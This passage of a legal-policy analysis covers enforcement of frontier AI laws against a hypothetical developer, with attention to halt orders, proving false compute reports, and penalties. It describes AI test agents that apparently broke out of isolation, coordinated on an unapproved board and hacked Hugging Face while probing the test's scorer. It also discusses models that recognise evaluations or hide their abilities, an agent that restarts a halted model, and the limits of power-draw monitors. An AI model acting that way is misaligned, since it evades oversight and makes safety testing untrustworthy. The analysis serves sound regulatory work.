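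They then charged one of the two, chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. Prosecutors said he had misled the FAA so that airlines could give pilots brief computer training instead of simulator training, which could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had changed the software without telling him, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. On 23 March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. One juror described the case as more a corporate and regulatory failure of communication, according to FLYING. Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, FLYING also reports.

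If the juror was right, knowledge at Boeing was divided. The engineers knew what the software did, Forkner knew what the FAA had been told, and perhaps nobody who knew both intended to deceive. The Boston approach might still make that a knowing deception by the company, but the Washington approach wouldn't. No court had to choose between them, because Boeing had already admitted that its employees deceived the FAA, and the acquittal didn't cancel that admission. A different jury can also reach a different conclusion about the company. In *Dotterweich*, the reverse happened, and the jury convicted the officer but not the company.

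Boeing's admission is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A large company may accept an account that blames two employees because a trial would cost more than the settlement, and because the account spares everyone above them. Forkner wasn't a party to the settlement and had strong reasons to contest that account.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. That left Boeing free to contest the government's reasons for charging it as a corporation, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million of spending on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal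 of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). They did so partly because a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability that passengers' safety required. The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held on 31 March 2026 that victims have no general right to appeal a dismissal, and it later refused to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Nobody can force prosecutors to take a company to trial, even though broad rules of attribution make it easy to charge one.

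### Affiliates and cloud providers

A halt order binds Tarn's affiliates because otherwise a sister company could run the model. Section 8(d)(2) of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require that an affiliate know about the order, so a foreign affiliate could owe penalties for a few days before anyone told it about the order.

The definition of an affiliate covers companies that control, or are controlled by, another company "through an intermediary", whereas most statutes say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, it includes a company that Tarn owns through a holding company but not one that Tarn owns outright. Judges might read in the word "directly", and a wholly owned company that knew of the order and helped Tarn would be bound in any case. It would still be better to fix the definition.

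The order binds suppliers only if they have notice of it and act in concert with the developer. Suppose Tarn rents its servers from a company called Corrie Cloud. A letter from the Commerce Department to Corrie's lawyers clearly gives Corrie notice. If a support technician merely read about the order in the news, Corrie could argue that his knowledge had nothing to do with his job and so wasn't the company's.

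It is less clear whether leaving the machines on counts as acting in concert, and courts have reached different results in cases on injunctions. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a court had ordered two people to remove defamatory posts from a complaints website. The website's owner knew of the order but left the posts up. The Seventh Circuit held that the order didn't bind the owner, who had done nothing to help the two people since it was issued. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), record companies had obtained an order against a pirate music site. Cloudflare, whose servers directed visitors to the site, argued that its service was automatic and that the site would exist without it. A federal judge in New York held that Cloudflare was bound because it knew about the order and kept connecting users to the site.

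Corrie is much closer to Cloudflare. Tarn's model uses Corrie's electricity, chips and network each time it answers, and Corrie can stop supplying them. If Corrie has notice and knows which machines run the model, it should stop those machines by the order's deadline. It needn't delete the weights, because the Secretary's power to suspend doesn't extend to storage.

Corrie may not know which machines those are, since customers often encrypt their work. Tarn might also be renting thousands of chips for a weather model that the order doesn't mention. Corrie could then cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social-media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the group behind it used their ordinary services. That argument holds until Corrie has a specific reason to suspect particular machines. If its engineers say that one cluster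 is almost certainly serving the halted model, and its managers decide not to ask Tarn, a court could treat the managers as if they knew. The Secretary could avoid most of the dispute by sending Corrie a copy of the order with a list of Tarn's accounts.

The company that sold Corrie its chips last year isn't liable, because it has done nothing since the order and can't switch the chips off. Its position would be different if it learned of the order and then delivered new servers that it knew Tarn wanted for the suspended model.

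A supplier can also share responsibility for a false report. If Corrie gives Tarn an altered usage record to send to the Under Secretary, and knows what the record is for, federal law treats both as guilty of the false statement. If Tarn tricks Corrie into sending officials a false record, only Tarn is guilty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these rules require a person who did something, and in July 2026 there may not have been one. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated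 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

If an OpenAI employee had broken in to help the company, he would have committed a federal crime and OpenAI would have been criminally liable for his act. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access without authorisation, and nothing in METR's account suggests that any human at OpenAI intended such access. The rule in *New York Central* doesn't supply that intent, because an agent under that rule is a person to whom a company has given authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

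Treating the system as an instrument works well where liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A Canadian tribunal took that approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit over harm by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

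Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and a court would ask how well OpenAI had isolated the agents, whether anyone was watching them and how quickly somebody could have stopped them. Since July, developers can no longer argue that a coordinated break-in by hundreds of test agents is too strange to foresee. But a negligence suit depends on a victim with provable losses who is willing to sue, and an agent may do something alarming that costs nobody any money.

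### A false report that no person wrote

Suppose Tarn uses an AI system to draft its public report on a new model. According to the files, outside experts tested an early version for two days, but the system writes that they tested the final version for two weeks. Tarn's compliance officer is busy and publishes the draft without reading it.

Tarn has made a false statement, because it published the report under its own name. In California, it could claim the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The officer acted in good faith, but publishing a safety report that no human has read is hard to call reasonable when everyone in the industry knows that language models invent facts. In Europe, the Commission could fine Tarn for negligence if Tarn sent it the same text in answer to a request. Under section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act, however, Tarn probably wouldn't be liable, because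 no person knew that the statement was inaccurate. If the officer had read the draft and noticed the error, Tarn would be liable. A company could therefore reduce its risk under the Act by checking its drafts less, unless its managers had guessed that a draft was probably false and a court found them wilfully blind.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes closing this gap by holding a company responsible for an algorithm, as it is for an employee, if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Tarn controls its drafting system and benefits from a reassuring report, so the falsehood would be Tarn's. A court would still have to decide whether the system "knew" the truth. The correct figure was in its files, but the error isn't a lie if the model simply miscopied the number, as language models can do.

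The employee comparison could also work against Hugging Face. A worker who hacks another company to cheat on a test set by his employer is acting for himself, and the employer could plausibly argue that the hacking was not part of his job. If judges applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's agents, OpenAI might escape the liability that the comparison was meant to impose.

A duty to prevent wrongdoing avoids the question of what the system knew. Under a British law in force since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The fraud must be committed by a human or at least a legal person, so the offence wouldn't cover Tarn's drafting system. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion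 or theft "if such conduct is committed by an individual". Congress could use similar wording to require developers to take reasonable steps to stop their systems from doing anything that would count as hacking or lying to a regulator if a person did it.

This looks like the best available answer. It applies before anyone is hurt, and the developer, which has the records, would have to show what precautions it took. But courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable for systems that change every few months. Some developers would also spend more on documenting their procedures than on making them work.

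### Punishing the system

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch seriously consider convicting the AI system itself. They argue that because the law already punishes companies, the usual objection that a machine has no mind and so can't deserve punishment isn't decisive. A conviction might show victims that society condemns what happened, and the risk of having a valuable system destroyed would give its owner a reason to be careful. They nevertheless reject the idea, because the law can get most of these benefits with fewer drawbacks by putting new duties on people. They suggest, for example, designating a person to answer for each system.

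They are right to reject it. An AI system owns nothing that a court could take. Deleting it punishes the developer, which a fine would do more directly. If the purpose is to stop a dangerous model, a halt order does so without a trial. There is also a real danger that executives would use a convicted model as a scapegoat, as Forkner's lawyers said Boeing had used their client.

Newer proposals mostly avoid punishment. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when users ask them to. Such agents would help with Tarn's false report if they worked, but someone still has to be held responsible when they don't. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would rule out legal personhood for AI systems and leave responsibility for harm with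 their developers, owners and users.

For a halt order, ordinary rules may be enough. Suppose Tarn shuts down every copy, and on Monday night an AI agent that manages its servers restarts one to finish a task. Tarn owes the civil penalty from that night, because the penalty doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Nobody has committed a crime yet. If an engineer notices the copy on Tuesday, knows about the order and leaves the copy running until Friday to get her own work done, she may have committed one, and so may Tarn.

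## How a false report or a breach could be proved

Tarn Labs keeps the records of what happened on the machines it used, so to prove that it lied in a report or defied a halt order, the government would have to check those records against information held by others. Claims about training compute are the easiest to check this way, because a run above 10^26 operations occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer usually buys the chips, or time on them, from someone else.

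### Two estimates of training compute

Investigators can estimate a run's compute from the model, with the rule of 6 × parameters × training tokens, or from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips have to wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish.

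Suppose a large developer rents 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. At full speed, the run would total about 7.7 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, it would total about 3.1 × 10^26, three times the American threshold of 10^26. The developer could have stayed under the threshold only if utilisation was below about 13 percent.

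That would be a poor result for such an expensive run. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. *Estimation*, in which the research institute Epoch AI explains how it fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

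But some figures are lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady training on newer Nvidia chips, and an average of 18 percent when slow periods after restarts are included. *EngGPT2* (2026), in which a developer totals its own compute to compare it with the EU threshold, reports 21 percent for the main phase and 14 and 8 percent for two others. At 18 percent, the run on 100,000 chips would still total 1.4 × 10^26. To fall below the threshold, most of the run would have to be nearly as inefficient as EngGPT2's worst phase.

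The developer would also have to explain its spending. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $432 million. A company that achieved 12 percent utilization when 40 percent was possible paid that much for work it could have bought for about $130 million, and somebody would have complained about the waste in writing.

### What the gap proves

In a civil suit, the rental records and the usual range would probably be enough to show that a figure below 10^26 was false, unless the developer had a good explanation. The best explanation would be that some of the chips were doing other work. If half of them were being used to answer customers' questions, an ordinary utilisation of 25 percent on the other half would give 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The dispute would then be over how many chips were used for the model, which can't be determined from chip-hours alone. The Joint Research Centre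 also recommends leaving out abandoned experiments, which can use a lot of computing without contributing to the final model.

If the government had to produce clear and convincing evidence, it would need records that rule out these other uses. A criminal conviction would require still more evidence, because the estimate shows at most that the number was wrong, not that anyone sent it wilfully.

The estimate based on the model can also be wrong. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. An investigator who used the larger number would get 4.8 × 10^26 and accuse an innocent company. To save memory, training programs may also discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The figures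 for Beam leave out this repeated work, but a court could include it because the FRONTIER Act's definition refers to computing "for" the training run.

It is therefore best to make both estimates. Tarn's main run comes to 1.2 × 10^26 by either method, so Tarn would have to lie about its chips and also about the model's size or the amount of text to make a much lower figure look consistent. The number format also matters because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If the large developer had used that format throughout, it would have needed a utilisation below 6.5 percent to stay under the threshold.

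Outsiders without access to documents can detect only large lies. Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction, even for its most reliable class of estimates. If an outsider estimated the large run at 3.1 × 10^26, the low end of that range would still be slightly above the threshold. But an estimate of 1.3 × 10^26 for Tarn could mean as little as 4.3 × 10^25, which is well below it. A model's scores on standard tests also give a rough idea of its compute, but better training methods can raise scores without more compute, so the scores are a reason to ask questions rather than evidence of a lie.

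Voluntary disclosure would be of limited help. The appendix to *What Carries Forward?* (2026) lists what a transparency index asks developers to publish, including the amount and type of hardware, the time taken and the company that supplied the computing. Those facts are nearly everything the hardware estimate needs. But the index asks for total compute to only one significant figure, so 0.96 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26 would both appear as 1 × 10^26. In the EU, developers must keep records of how they made their estimates, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. If Tarn has no such record, its absence is much easier to prove than a false total.

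### Bills, chip sales and electricity

A cloud provider's bill is probably the best single piece of evidence, because the provider wrote it to get paid, not to help Tarn with a regulator. It shows how many chips Tarn rented and when. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could subpoena documents and testimony and administer oaths. The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. Congress, contains no subpoena power, so the Attorney General might have to sue before demanding the provider's records. That is the wrong order, because the records may show whether a suit is justified.

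If Tarn owned its chips, investigators could use sales records. Outsiders already follow the chip trade closely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a public dataset of computing clusters that lists their chips, location and estimated power draw. This sort of research can reveal that a company has a cluster it never mentioned, but not which model the company trained there.

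Electricity bills have the same limitation, because a busy data centre's bill looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. No company can hide 100,000 H100s from its power supplier, though, since by Epoch's method they draw about 138 megawatts with their servers and cooling.

Tarn's own logs would fill the gap, and they almost certainly exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says frontier companies probably track their computing meticulously to control costs and plan ahead. To verify a hardware estimate, officials would need logs of how busy the chips were over the entire run, which the Joint Research Centre lists among the core requirements. If Tarn can edit a log, it is weaker evidence than a bill Tarn can't change. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes digitally signed records that tie a finished model to the type of chip, the start and end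 times and a checksum of the training logs. The signature would reveal later changes, but it wouldn't show that the entries were true when Tarn signed them.

### Measuring the chips from outside

Researchers are trying to check what chips are doing without trusting their owner. Every operation uses energy, so an inspector could meter a machine's power supply to work out how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone are weak evidence against an owner who wants to deceive. On Nvidia A100 chips, the readings could miss hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of what the machine could openly have done. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work under strict conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6 percent.

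On 100,000 H100s over 90 days, even 6 percent would be about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is under the American threshold but more than four times the European one.

The kind of work a chip is doing may be easier to determine. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current while it did the work its owner had declared. The system then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training, including training that the experimenter had tried to disguise. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

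This is impressive for one chip running a small model, but a court would want to know more. At the same rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so an alarm could justify an inspection but not a penalty. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If the recording is flawed, the system can miss hidden training without giving any warning. Kimpson didn't test the method against an owner who adapts to the detector. It is safest to assume that a determined company could evade any one measurement, and that evading several measurements and the cloud bill at once would be much harder.

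Sensors don't help if the inspector doesn't know the chips exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to check the work a cluster's owner has declared, and excludes undeclared chips from its scope. Officials would have to find those through sales records, electricity use or somebody who worked at the site.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor would be little help in proving that Tarn's compute figure was false. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has hidden its compute appears to have no duty to be audited. In the yearly audit of large developers, the auditor also checks whether the company followed its safety framework, not how many operations it used.

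Auditors are better placed to catch other lies. An auditor who read Tarn's claim about outside experts could ask for their contract and see that they had two days. For very large developers, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This power is strong because a developer that invented a test result would have to expect someone to repeat the test.

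The independent verification organization that audits a very large developer might not report a lie it finds. It may refer breaches of the rules on its work to the Attorney General but doesn't have to, unless it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Its assessment report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the Under Secretary sees it. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

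A whistleblower can supply evidence of what people knew, which meters and bills can't. Suppose an engineer at Tarn says she calculated 1.3 × 10^26, sent the figure to her manager and was told to report only the last stage. That is close to a complete case, particularly if she kept the message. Her word alone would be weaker, because Tarn's lawyers would try to discredit her, for example by asking about her last performance review. Her account is most convincing when a cloud bill supports it.

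The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. The Under Secretary must review developers' incident reports but only "may" review the public's, which is odd when the purpose is to find out what developers have left out. The channel also only covers incidents, so the engineer with the compute figure would have no obvious place to send it. The bill doesn't protect her job either, although California lets employees sue over retaliation. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it.

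### Proof that a model is off

Proving that a halt order was obeyed is harder than proving that a training run took place, because it means proving that something didn't happen. A running copy of a model also needs far less of a cluster than a training run does. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Tarn's 500-billion-parameter model take up about a terabyte and fit on two servers with eight H100s each. Tarn's cluster of 30,000 chips has 3,750 such servers, so a meter on the building would not detect the engineers' copy.

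Investigators would do better to start with the weights than with the power readings. They could list every place Tarn stored the weights, check who opened those files after the deadline and ask the cloud provider which machines stayed busy. They could also look for work produced by a copy of the model that kept running. If Tarn's engineers submitted code on Thursday that the halted model wrote on Wednesday, investigators would have little need for the power readings.

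The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. Congress, would make a false report or a breach easier to prove. It would require a halted company to preserve telemetry, or automatic records, which should show whether the model answered anything after the order. The company would also have to confirm the shutdown. A company that left a model running could otherwise say nothing, but under this duty it would have to stop the model, admit that it hadn't, refuse to answer, or lie to a federal department.

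The bill would then require the Secretary of Homeland Security to verify the confirmation through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Telemetry alone would be a poor choice, because a copy run outside the normal system may send none. The duty to verify also begins only when the company confirms. If Tarn never confirmed, it would owe penalties for that, but the Secretary would not have to inspect. It would be better to start the inspection at the order's deadline, whatever the company says.

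Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require developers to preserve evidence or confirm a shutdown. The Secretary of Commerce could make proof of a complete shutdown a condition for lifting an order, but a developer that preferred to wait for the order to lapse could ignore that condition. Section 1519, the records-concealment law that prosecutors used against Cruise, doesn't help when a system routinely deletes its logs every week. Congress should copy both requirements from the other bill.

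### Volkswagen and models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that an honestly run test shows how the product behaves, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. They contained software that recognised official emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. The test results were real, but they were a poor measure of the cars' pollution on the road. Independent researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Admissions by the company and criminal convictions followed.

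An AI model may also notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently noticed they were being tested, since they seem to have been studying the test's scoring program. Their attack makes it unsafe to assume that a model treats a test like any other task. It isn't evidence that models behave better when they notice a test, because these agents behaved badly.

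Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised the test, but a language model could learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and its developer might not know. So if Tarn reports that its model refused 98 of 100 requests to help with a cyberattack, and the model refused because it recognised the requests as a test, the report is true but may badly mislead readers about how the model would respond to real requests.

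Whether Tarn's report breaks the law depends mostly on what Tarn had seen. If its engineers trained the model to spot safety tests and refuse only during them, they did what Volkswagen did with emissions tests. The report would still be literally accurate, and Tarn's lawyers would cite *Thompson*, the 2025 decision on true but misleading statements. But section 1001 also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", and a model built to fool its testers fits those words well.

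In a more likely case, the engineers notice the model writing, in its notes on a task, that a request looks artificial. They repeat the experiment with more realistic requests, and the model refuses only 70. If Tarn publishes the first result of 98 and omits the 70, it knowingly conveys a false impression about the results of a risk assessment, which section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act forbids. California's ban would cover this too.

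If the engineers saw a few such notes and didn't follow them up, section 4(e) probably wouldn't apply, because a suspicion isn't knowledge. In California, Tarn would have to show that publishing the 98 without a warning was reasonable, which gets harder to argue as evaluation awareness becomes better known. Unfortunately, a developer that never looked for signs of it currently has the best defence. Officials could change that by asking on the reporting form whether the model showed signs of recognising the tests and how the developer checked. "No signs" would then be a false answer if engineers had seen some, and "we did not check" would at least warn the reader.

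The two federal bills would treat a model's deceptive behaviour very differently. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The bill exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but a test of hacking ability has another purpose, so a model deliberately doing badly on one could count as a reportable incident. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, so a model that hid its abilities only when it was being tested would never meet that bill's definition of an incident, even though hiding them makes the tests unreliable.

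Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use is the equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. Outside researchers can do some of this with a public model by giving it ordinary work and seeing what it does. They can't do it with a model that only Tarn's staff use, so the comparison would have to rely on Tarn's own usage records, which is another reason to make developers keep such records.

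### Self-incrimination and compelled reports

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence that would incriminate them, but companies have no such privilege. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) is the usual authority. Tarn would have to hand over its training logs in response to a valid subpoena even if they proved a crime, but its head of training could decline to say why he reported 8 × 10^24.

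Documents can show that a figure was false or that a copy kept running, so the government could often win a civil case without testimony from anyone at Tarn. To convict an individual, it has to prove that person's state of mind, and the person may stay silent. Prosecutors would then look for emails or a colleague willing to testify. Under *Rylander*, however, silence can't support a plea that obeying an order was impossible.

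The law would also compel a developer to write down evidence against itself in incident reports. Suppose thieves copy Tarn's weights, and Tarn reports within 72 hours that a server had no password. That report might be the government's best evidence that Tarn hadn't followed the security measures in its published framework. The FRONTIER Act would let only officials who need the report see it, but nothing in the bill bars its use in court, including by state attorneys general who opt in. Tarn couldn't object on grounds of self-incrimination. The engineer who left the password off might have reason to object if Tarn told her to write the report, so Tarn would be wise to ask someone else.

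Developers will object that they can't be candid if any incident report may be used as evidence against them. They have a point, since a company that expects to be sued will have lawyers remove useful details. But a complete ban on using the reports would let a developer protect itself by reporting its own misconduct early. A sensible compromise would keep a report out of any penalty suit over conduct it honestly describes, while letting the government prove the same facts with other evidence. Lying in a report should remain punishable. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a milder approach by giving credit for voluntary disclosure.

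### Trade secrets and redactions

Confidentiality can weaken a case. In the yearly audits under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could stop the auditor from taking notes, copying files or removing them from the building, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The concern is legitimate, because a copy of the weights or of a method for making a weapon is dangerous. But an auditor who saw a false test record and couldn't copy it or take notes would have only their memory as evidence, while the developer kept the original. The rules for the assessments of very large developers are better, because restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, the report must describe any material limits on access, and both sides must keep the supporting material for at least five years.

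The bill also requires a large developer to show the Attorney General its yearly audit report on request, but only in redacted form. The Under Secretary should receive a complete copy under the general rule on redactions. The Attorney General would thus see less than the Under Secretary, even though the Attorney General has to prove the case and the Under Secretary only monitors the company. For the assessments of very large developers, both can demand the unredacted report.

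Both bills exempt much of what developers submit from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption in the AI Kill Switch Act covers all nonpublic information that companies submit under it, so journalists and researchers couldn't use freedom-of-information law to obtain a confirmation of shutdown and compare it with what they had seen. Some secrecy is necessary, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a statement that a model was shut down at noon on 1 March would not, and publishing it would let customers, competitors and Tarn's own engineers notice if it was untrue.

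## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

Even if the government can prove a breach, Tarn Labs may decide that the penalty is worth paying. The economist Gary Becker modelled that choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a company that cares only about money obeys the law if

p × F > G

The expected penalty is p × F, where p is the probability that the company has to pay and F is the size of the penalty. The penalty deters a breach only if p × F is greater than G, the company's gain from the breach. If Tarn would gain $20 million from a false report and has a one in four chance of having to pay the penalty, only a penalty above $80 million deters it.

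The model doesn't describe every company, because many obey rules they could profitably break. But the law also has to deter managers like Donald Blankenship, who said it was cheaper to break the mine-safety laws and pay the fines.

### The penalties compared with revenue

Most of the penalties below are maximums, so a judge or official could impose much less. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, is the main exception because it sets a minimum.

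| Law or bill | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Missing document, false statement, unreported incident, or failure to follow the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Misleading information, or another breach by a developer of general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
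| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Breach of a reporting duty | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Defying a halt order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; if wilful, also a fine of up to $1 million, ten years in prison, or both |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No working off switch, or no incident report | Up to $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Breach of the emergency-order rules | Up to $20 million a day |
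| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Refusing government testing, or releasing a model while refusing | At least $1 million a day |

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the drop from an earlier figure of about $70 billion partly to a change in accounting. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

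| Company | Revenue per day | $1 million | $10 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | $2.7 million | 37% of a day | 365% | 730% |
| OpenAI | $137 million | 0.7% | 7% | 15% |
| Anthropic | $185 million | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |

A fixed penalty therefore hurts Tarn far more than the companies most likely to build the most dangerous models. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes.

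To meet opponents' concerns, California's legislators cut this maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In Becker's terms, they reduced both the penalty and the probability of having to pay it.

The EU caps fines at a percentage of a company's revenue in the previous year, so the cap lags behind when a company grows quickly. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If the previous year means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition cases, Anthropic could owe at most about $138 million for a decision in 2026, less than it took in on an average day in the third quarter of that year. A decision in 2027 could cost it more than $1 billion for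 the same breach.

### Thirty days of defiance

A halt order on one model doesn't stop all of a developer's revenue. OpenAI sells several models and added a cheaper one in October, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, so a customer who switches to an older Anthropic model keeps paying.

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue gets 40 percent of it from the halted model, and half of that would move to its other models. Obeying the order then costs it 20 percent of its revenue, or $37 million a day. It also saves money by not running the model, though less if it has already committed to paying for its chips. If it saves $12 million a day, defying the order is worth $25 million a day, or $750 million over 30 days.

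The developer could owe at most $300 million under the FRONTIER Act and $600 million under the AI Kill Switch Act for one continuing violation over those 30 days. On these assumptions, it would gain more from the breach than it paid in fines, even if it were certain to pay the maximum. The fines stop deterring once a breach is worth more than $10 million a day under the first Act or $20 million a day under the second. If the developer has only an even chance of being penalised, those thresholds fall to $5 million and $10 million, and deterring a breach worth $25 million a day would require a penalty of more than $50 million a day.

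If all of Tarn's revenue came from the halted model, 30 days of sales would be worth at most $82 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine would deter Tarn if the probability of paying it were above 27 percent. Keeping a model on sale to the public after a halt order is about as easy to detect as any breach could be. The engineers' private copy is harder to detect but worth less. If it saved Tarn $200,000 a day, or $6 million in 30 days, a 3 percent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter Tarn.

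Government lawyers might count several violations a day, for instance one for each copy of the model or each company in the group. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, doesn't specify how to count violations or what factors judges should weigh in setting the penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before Congress, lists factors such as the gravity of the breach and the company's record, but not what the company gained from the breach. Congress should add that factor, as it did in the Clean Water Act. A penalty of, say, three times the gain would deter a company of any size that expected to pay it more than a third of the time.

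### The price of a false report

Suppose Tarn understates its training compute, skips its safety tests and releases its model a month early, gaining $25 million. In California, it might owe $5 million for five violations, so it would profit even if it were certain to be caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe $200 million for a model report that was missing for 200 days, and a 13 percent chance of having to pay that much would be enough to deter it.

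The penalty is less clear if Tarn publishes the report on time but lies in it. Tarn would argue that it made the false statement once and owes at most $1 million. The government would answer that the violation continues every day until Tarn corrects the report, so the maximum after a year would be $365 million. Section 4(e) forbids *making* an inaccurate statement, which favours Tarn. Congress could settle this by penalising the failure to correct a statement, as the New York State Legislature did for registrations.

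A company that hides its lie long enough may also escape a civil penalty. Federal law generally gives the government five years to sue for one, and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the five years begin when the fraud occurs, not when the government discovers it.

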